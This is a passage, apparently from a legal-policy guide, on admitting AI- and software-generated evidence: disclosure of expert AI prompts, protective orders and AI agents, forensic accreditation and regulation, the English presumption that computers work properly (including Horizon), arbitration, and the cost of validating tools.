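A Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026 directs prosecutors judging corporate compliance to consider whether a company's records reliably show what people told an AI system to do and what the system did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). It mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider does not store prompts and outputs. The memorandum creates no legal duty and does not govern evidence at trial. But a company that chose zero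 retention for good privacy reasons could have no log when it wants to offer the output in court, so it should keep its own copy.

### Prompts and work-product protection

The log that would reveal a selected run may also reveal a party's legal strategy. US law generally protects work product, the material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. The federal rules extend this protection to an expert's draft reports and most of her communications with the lawyers, but they also require her final report to give the basis and reasons for her opinions. Her prompts could be protected as work product, or they could be part of the basis she must disclose.

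A Connecticut case has produced the clearest rulings so far. The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven and hired the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes as an expert. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Oreskes's research assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents. Oreskes called it "a sieve". CLF told Shell that nobody had saved the experimental prompts.

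In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose the prompts that its expert's team had used to produce her report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first federal decision of its kind. CLF had argued that the prompts were outside the scope of discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence. Farrish replied that an expert's methodology is "fair ground for discovery" (quoted in Reason's *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery*). According to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, CLF then asked the district judge to suspend the order, arguing that it demanded material that did not exist.

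The judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order while he considered CLF's objections, and rejected all of them in November. He also reasoned more broadly that prompts that determine which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, so they should be disclosed with the report even if the other side doesn't ask for them. CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply.

Oliver's reasoning makes sense, because an expert can't take account of a document that the model removed before she started reading. But an order can't recover prompts that nobody saved, and the prompts alone wouldn't show which relevant documents the model rejected. Estimating how many it missed requires reading a random sample of the rejected documents. If a reviewer read 300 and found none that mattered, the 95% upper bound on the share of rejected documents that are relevant would be about 1%. If the model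 had rejected a million documents, 10,000 of them could still be relevant. CLF's team could do this check without the lost prompts, as long as it knows which documents the model rejected.

The shop owner is a party and not an expert, so the Connecticut ruling doesn't directly cover him. Minerva26 writes that three other rulings, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, *United States v. Heppner* and *Morgan v. V2X*, dealt with parties' own use of AI, and that such decisions depend on who was typing and why. He would have a reasonable claim to privacy for a conversation about how to question the partner, but a much weaker one for the instructions that produced the voice program, since he wants the jury to rely on its output. He should keep the two kinds of conversation separate from the start. If he has mixed them, a judge could read the log privately and remove the parts about strategy.

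The partner's expert is restricted too, because courts often issue protective orders that limit what each side may do with the other's confidential files, and uploading those files to a hosted model may break one. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a ruling of 2 December 2026 against Alan Tillman, who was representing himself in a trademark suit brought by Airbnb. Tillman had let OpenAI's Codex, connected to his ChatGPT account, work in a folder that held Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to it, and that Tillman should first have certified in writing the safeguards the order required.

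An expert who wants to rerun a confidential analysis should read the protective order before opening the files. If the order forbids hosted models, she can ask the judge to change it, or run an open-weight model on a computer with no internet connection. Working offline keeps the files private, but if the original analysis used a hosted model, she will be testing a different model.

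## Accreditation, regulators and the cost of validation

In the shop owner's lawsuit, the judge and the partner have to find the faults in one program with whatever time and money they have. An outside body could do some of that work before a case begins by assessing the laboratory that uses a tool or setting rules for everyone in a field. Most such schemes are designed for organisations that will use the same method many times, so they are poorly suited to a program written for one lawsuit.

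### What an assessor looks at

Forensic laboratories usually seek accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. It covers impartiality, staff, equipment, records and methods. A laboratory that develops its own method, or uses a standard one outside its intended scope, has to validate it as thoroughly as the intended use requires and record the procedure and results. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of test samples. The laboratory decides what its work requires, and the assessors judge whether that is reasonable.

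A note in the standard lets a laboratory treat off-the-shelf software in general use as sufficiently validated within the range it was designed for. That is sensible for a spreadsheet program that adds up columns, but the note doesn't cover a formula that somebody types into the spreadsheet, or voice-login software that somebody uses to identify a man who is shouting.

The shop owner could not realistically get his program accredited before trial. He could ask an accredited laboratory to add it to its list of methods, but the laboratory would need a written procedure, trained staff, a validation study and probably an assessment, all for a single comparison. He could still follow the standard's requirements for a new method and give the judge the records, which would show more about this program than a certificate would.

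ISO 21043 is a newer series written for forensic science. Its five parts cover vocabulary, the recovery and storage of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. Examiners who follow the part on interpretation consider how probable their findings are under competing explanations, which is the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio. A printout that reads "match, 94%" does not give those probabilities. The owner's expert could follow the series in a single case, but would still need test data.

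The US guidelines for DNA software are more specific. The Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, an FBI-supported group of laboratory scientists, published them in 2015. They list studies for the developer to run and others for each laboratory, including tests with very little DNA, unequal contributions and a deliberately incorrect number of contributors. They set no pass mark. The guidelines are voluntary, but laboratories that take part in the national DNA database must meet separate FBI standards, which also require validation.

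The maker of a one-off DNA program could run the studies expected of a developer. The studies expected of a laboratory would be harder, because they need known mixtures processed with the same equipment and chemistry as the evidence. If a police laboratory processed the evidence, only that laboratory could easily produce those mixtures, and it has no duty to help a litigant test a program. The same difficulty arose with STRmix in *Hillary*, even though STRmix had an experienced developer.

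### England's regulator and the gap for voices

England and Wales have turned forensic standards into law. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 defines forensic science broadly but leaves the Regulator to decide which activities a binding code will cover, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021*. The second version of the Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025) came into force on 2 October 2025. It binds anyone who carries out a listed activity for the criminal justice system, including lone practitioners and police officers whose job titles don't mention forensics.

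For some activities, the practitioner's organisation must be accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, to both an international standard and the code itself. For others, it only has to follow the code's governance rules and a specified framework. If the Regulator believes that somebody's work creates a substantial risk of prejudicing an investigation or the course of justice, the Regulator can investigate, demand documents, issue a compliance notice or ask a court for an injunction. A breach of the code does not automatically make evidence inadmissible, but under the Act a court can take the breach into account.

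The code covers DNA analysis, locating phones from cell-site data, specialist video work, and acquiring, converting and processing audio. But it lists "speech and audio analysis" among the activities to which it does not yet apply. A police technician who converts a recording of a threatening call therefore has to comply, but a colleague who then says whose voice it is does not, even though that task is much easier to get badly wrong.

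The code also applies to work for the defence. If Joshua Puloka had stood trial in London, the filmmaker who enhanced his video would probably have needed to comply, even though he worked alone. The shop owner would not need to comply, because his case is civil and the code covers only criminal matters. Ministers could extend later versions to other purposes by order.

A smaller reform could help with activities that the code leaves out. In June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that it would be useful for expert reports to state what regulation applies to the expert, or that none does (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). It postponed a final decision on the change until the family courts' rule committee had considered a similar proposal. The committee's view was also that procedure rules can't decide whether expert evidence is admissible, which remains a matter for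 the common law. The change would cost almost nothing, and it would require a voice expert to state in writing that nobody regulates the work.

### Brussels, Sydney and Washington

The European Union regulates the tool rather than the forensic practitioner. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for use by or for law enforcement to evaluate the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation or prosecution. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. An agency that develops such a system for its own use counts as a provider and has the same duties. An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

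For this category, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. A police force could therefore build, assess and use a tool without an outside laboratory running it on known samples. The wording is also open to dispute, because a program that looks for signs of a deepfake plainly evaluates the reliability of evidence, but a voice-comparison program arguably produces new evidence. Breaking the rules can lead to fines, but whether a court may admit the output still depends on national law. A private litigant who builds a tool for their own civil claim falls outside this category because they aren't acting for the police.

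The Supreme Court of New South Wales addressed private litigants more directly in a practice note that took effect in February 2025. An expert may not use generative AI to prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. The request must identify the program and its version, the documents the expert wants to give it, the proposed use and the expected benefit. An expert who gets permission must disclose which parts of the report relied on the program and attach a record of its use, such as the prompts.

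Under this rule, Charles Ranson would have had to keep the Copilot prompts that he couldn't remember in the *Weber* trust case. But the note doesn't require an error rate, and it defines generative AI as technology that creates new content. That definition covers chatbots but probably not a program that only scores the similarity of two voices, so an expert could use an untested program of that kind without asking permission under the note.

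The United States has no national forensic regulator. Federal judges apply Rule 702, and most technical standards are voluntary unless a state or a funding programme makes them compulsory. In Texas, forensic analysis of physical evidence is generally inadmissible in criminal cases if the laboratory was not accredited, but the law exempts several kinds of work, including digital evidence.

| | Whom it binds | What it requires | If they don't comply | The shop owner's program |
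|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: forensic code | Anyone doing listed work for criminal cases | Quality management and valid methods, often with accreditation | Regulator may intervene; court may consider the breach | Not covered |
| EU: AI Act, from December 2027 | Mainly providers of listed police tools | Documentation, logs, oversight, suitable accuracy | Fines and orders | Not covered |
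| New South Wales: practice note | Experts in the Supreme Court | Permission, disclosure and records | Court may refuse the report | Covered only if an expert uses generative AI |
| US federal courts: Rule 702 | Parties who call experts | Proof of a reliable method, reliably applied | Judge excludes the opinion | Covered if an expert presents it |

Only the American rule reliably applies to the program itself, and only through an expert's testimony. Its weakness is that each judge must assess the program from scratch, often when one side cannot afford to explain what is missing. A regulator can learn about a method over many cases, but it tends to start with the established laboratories it already knows.

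### The presumption that the computer was right

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly, which favours whoever offers its output as evidence. If the opponent can show that it may not have been, the party relying on it has to prove that it was. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), explains how this presumption came about. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been "operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. The presumption has applied since 2000.

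The commission reasoned that proving a complex system was working properly could be difficult even when nobody seriously doubted the evidence, and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people had entered. In New York's FST program, the negative likelihood ratio was an obvious error, but for five years nobody outside the office noticed that the program was leaving out some loci. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) criticised the commission for reasoning from breath-test devices, which a technician can check against a sample of known concentration. It is much harder to check an accounting network with thousands of users this way.

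Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, was such a network. It showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. The Post Office prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran those branches, often as a private prosecutor, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) describes the 2024 Act of Parliament that quashed convictions in bulk. Horizon wasn't built to produce evidence, but the Post Office, which offered its output in court, had a stake in the cases and controlled most of the information about the system's faults.

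A presumption based on how well computers usually work is especially misleading in cases like these. Suppose a system serves 10,000 branches. In one year 20 managers steal, and the system correctly shows a shortfall at each of their branches. It also shows a false shortfall at 1% of the rest, or about 100. The system is right about 99% of the branches, but about 100 of the 120 managers it flags are innocent. Prosecutors look only at those 120, so the system's accuracy across all branches is the wrong figure to rely on.

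The presumption is rebuttable, which should have protected the sub-postmasters. But they were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to find the fault, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, which discusses the trial of Seema Misra. Misra went to prison in 2010 over a shortfall at a Surrey branch, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. A defendant normally needs the error logs to show that a system may be faulty, but a court may refuse to order their disclosure until there is some sign of a fault. Defendants who wanted FST's code had the same problem.

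According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government attributed the convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. A prosecutor who knew about a fault could indeed still hide it. But if the prosecution had to prove reliability in every disputed case, its lawyers would have to ask the system's operators for evidence, and a gap in that evidence would count against the prosecution instead of the defendant.

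The presumption would help the shop owner little even if an English court applied it to his program, because it covers only whether the computer was working correctly, not whether the program's method is sound.

### What became of the call for evidence

The call for evidence ran from January to April 2025. The ministry proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud-detection software. It wanted to exclude material that a device merely captures or records, and listed text messages, video footage, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readouts as examples.

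Text messages belong on that list, but a breathalyser calculates its reading from a measurement. The better reason for leaving breathalysers out is that courts handle many driving cases, as the ministry also mentions, and technicians can check the devices. AI-enhanced video would also cause trouble, because it looks like recorded footage but the software may have generated some of the detail.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny according to a system's complexity, with the burden of proof on the prosecution. Writing for the Bar Council, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby went further, proposing certificates of reliability for software, like the roadworthiness certificates that British cars need, and accreditation for developers and for the people who certify their work. He pointed out that CrowdStrike, whose software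 crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, sold it "as is" and without a warranty.

The comparison with cars works for a system that thousands of people use for years, but less well for a program written for one case, because the certificate would have to cover the recordings as well as the code. Requiring a certificate for every computer record would also be expensive when nobody disputes most of them.

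Baroness Chakrabarti's proposed amendment in the House of Lords dealt with that cost (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence in three situations: if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A prosecutor would not have had to prove the reliability of an undisputed email. The amendment left the factors judges should consider when assessing reliability to court rules, and much of its effect would have depended on them.

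Supporters also argued from other countries' laws. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, described a letter in which the minister said that France requires digital evidence to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict process for authentication. He observed that criminal justice still functioned in those countries. That answers the fear that such rules would stop the courts from working, but the three requirements are quite different. India's, as he described it, concerns authenticity, and an authentic record can still be wrong. Germany's sounds closest to validation.

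Baroness Kidron asked how somebody harmed by a computer fault could make a case without proper access to the system. In the same debate, Lord Beamish said the first conviction based on Capture, the Post Office's software before Horizon, was on its way to the Court of Appeal (Parallel Parliament). The defendant had died. The Post Office was opposing the appeal, even though it had at first said it had no information about Capture and campaigners had had to piece together how the software worked.

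Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, after meetings that gave Arbuthnot the impression that the minister was determined to deal with the problem through procedure rules. According to the record published by Westminster Brief, an opposition speaker complained that the government had already had enough time since the call for evidence closed.

The rules now under discussion are much narrower than the amendment. The minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) show that members worried about "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove in every case that a computer was working correctly. They approved draft rules, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts are meant to improve compliance with two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Under one of them, section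 129, if a machine's statement depends on information from a person, the party relying on the statement must prove that the information was accurate.

This would help if a clerk had typed the wrong amount into Horizon, but not if the software had changed a correct amount. The withdrawn amendment required proof of reliability only when there was a reasonable challenge, so it had already met the reasonable worry about having to prove every computer reliable. The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption was still in place eighteen months after the call for evidence opened.

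### Arbitrators and agencies

The shop owner and his former partner may never reach a court, because many business agreements send disputes to arbitration. In arbitration, the parties choose a private decision-maker, there is no jury, and the rules of evidence usually don't apply unless the parties adopt them. An arbitrator would probably admit the printout and then decide how much weight to give it. In the United States, a court can set aside an award if the arbitrator refused to hear relevant and important evidence, which gives arbitrators a reason to admit doubtful evidence.

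Parties to international arbitrations often adopt the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, which provide some of the protection of Rule 702. A party's expert must describe the methods and information behind an opinion, and the tribunal can exclude evidence or, after consulting the parties, appoint its own expert. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline on AI lets arbitrators require parties to disclose uses of AI that could affect the evidence or the outcome. Neither document sets an error rate or a method for testing a tool.

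An arbitrator who doesn't know the field may miss that "94%" means nothing, and the mistake may go uncorrected because courts rarely overturn an award for misjudging the evidence. The partner should ask early for a procedural order that requires the owner to hand over the program and its test results. He should also ask for a written ruling on how much weight the arbitrator gave the tool.

US federal agencies also have loose rules of evidence. In formal hearings, the Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to receive any oral or documentary evidence, though the agency must have a policy of excluding irrelevant or repetitive evidence. Its decision must still rest on reliable and substantial evidence. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a vocational expert at a disability hearing had relied partly on her own surveys to estimate how many jobs a former construction worker could do. She refused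 to hand over the survey data because it was confidential. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that her refusal did not automatically prevent the agency from relying on her figures.

The majority in *Biestek* left room for a hearing officer to distrust an expert who hides data, but rejected a fixed rule. An expert with a homemade program could cite the case to resist handing the program over. The comparison would be weak if the program had no test results, since the surveys in *Biestek* at least came from a recognised kind of work in the expert's field.

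Agencies build such tools themselves. Idaho's health department created a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found the formula so unreliable that using it to cut people's support violated their right to due process. The department had discarded most of its original records because of data problems. It took a class action to establish that the formula was unreliable, since a recipient appealing a single budget could hardly have shown that it was wrong for everyone. An agency with a general duty to test such formulas might have found the problem before it cut anyone's support.

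### Who can afford a test

The price of validation depends largely on how low an error rate the maker wants to demonstrate. Suppose each new speaker costs *c* dollars to recruit and record and supplies one independent trial. Since a test with no false matches gives an upper bound of about 3 divided by the number of trials, showing a bound of *b* costs about

3*c* ÷ *b*.

At $50 a speaker, the recordings would cost $3,000 for a bound of 5%, $15,000 for 1% and $150,000 for 0.1%. The owner would also have to pay for same-speaker tests and an expert's time. If his claim is worth $20,000, even the 1% test makes little sense.

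A laboratory that uses its program in 500 cases could spread the cost of a $150,000 study across them, at $300 each. A strict validation rule therefore costs a large laboratory very little per case but can shut out someone who needs a tool once. A loose rule hurts the same people differently, because it lets an agency use an untested program against hundreds of defendants, few of whom can pay to examine it. In the Lords debate, a peer recalled that a witness had warned an earlier inquiry that the technology mostly involved "high-volume data that is mostly about poor people". Lord Beamish said the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending Horizon.

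The amount of testing should therefore depend partly on how often the maker will use the tool. An agency that expects to use its own software for years has no good excuse to skip a proper study. A defendant who needs to answer one piece of evidence has a better case for a small test, for the same reasons that support a more lenient standard for the defence. A private plaintiff like the shop owner chose to bring the claim and to rely on the program, so he has less reason to expect leniency, but a judge could still accept a modest study when the claim is small.

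PROBabLE Futures' three levels depend on complexity, which is an imperfect guide. The five-hertz program is extremely simple, but a court should not admit it on a light check. Complexity is more useful for deciding how to test a program than whether to test it. The possible harm is a better basis for deciding how much testing to require. Even a small property claim needs some testing, though a 5% bound might be enough if there is other evidence. A prison sentence that rests mainly on the match would call for much stronger results.

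### Sharing the cost

A court-appointed expert can save both sides from paying for rival studies. Federal judges can appoint one under Rule 706, and in a civil case they usually decide how the parties share the fee. English civil courts can order the parties to use a single joint expert. In the shop owner's case, such an expert could run the whole voice comparison, so neither party would choose the recordings or the settings.

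Everyone may defer to a court-appointed expert who is wrong, so the judge should let both sides comment on the test plan before the expert starts and give them the data afterwards. If the partner has no money, even half the bill may be too much, and the court would have to make the owner pay more or find public funds.

Public test sets lower the cost of validation for everyone who needs it later. The forensic_eval_01 recordings are one such set, but they include no short, shouted calls. If a university recorded 300 people shouting into cheap phones, the next litigant with a similar case could use the recordings for almost nothing. Someone would have to pay for the first collection, and no single litigant has much reason to. Public recordings also end up in training data, so part of every collection should stay private.

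An independent testing body could keep that private part and run other people's software on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already does this for facial recognition. Developers submit their programs, and the institute runs them on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the error rates. A similar service for voice tools would leave the owner few chances to choose a favourable test. The service would need to limit how often he could submit a new version. It would also lose control of its private recordings if it sent them to a chatbot hosted by another company.

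Commercial tools raise a different obstacle, because a vendor's licence may forbid independent tests or restrict what the tester can publish. A research licence would let outside scientists test the product and publish their results, and the drafters of Rule 707 mentioned such licences in their discussion of access. Such a licence would cost the vendor little and help defendants, provided that it didn't let the vendor approve the results. It wouldn't help with a program that has only one user, because no researcher has a reason to study it.

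None of these services exists yet for a four-second threat on a bad phone line, so the owner should compare the price of a proper test with that of other evidence. The phone company's records might show which number the call came from, and a subpoena for them would probably cost far less than recording 300 volunteers.
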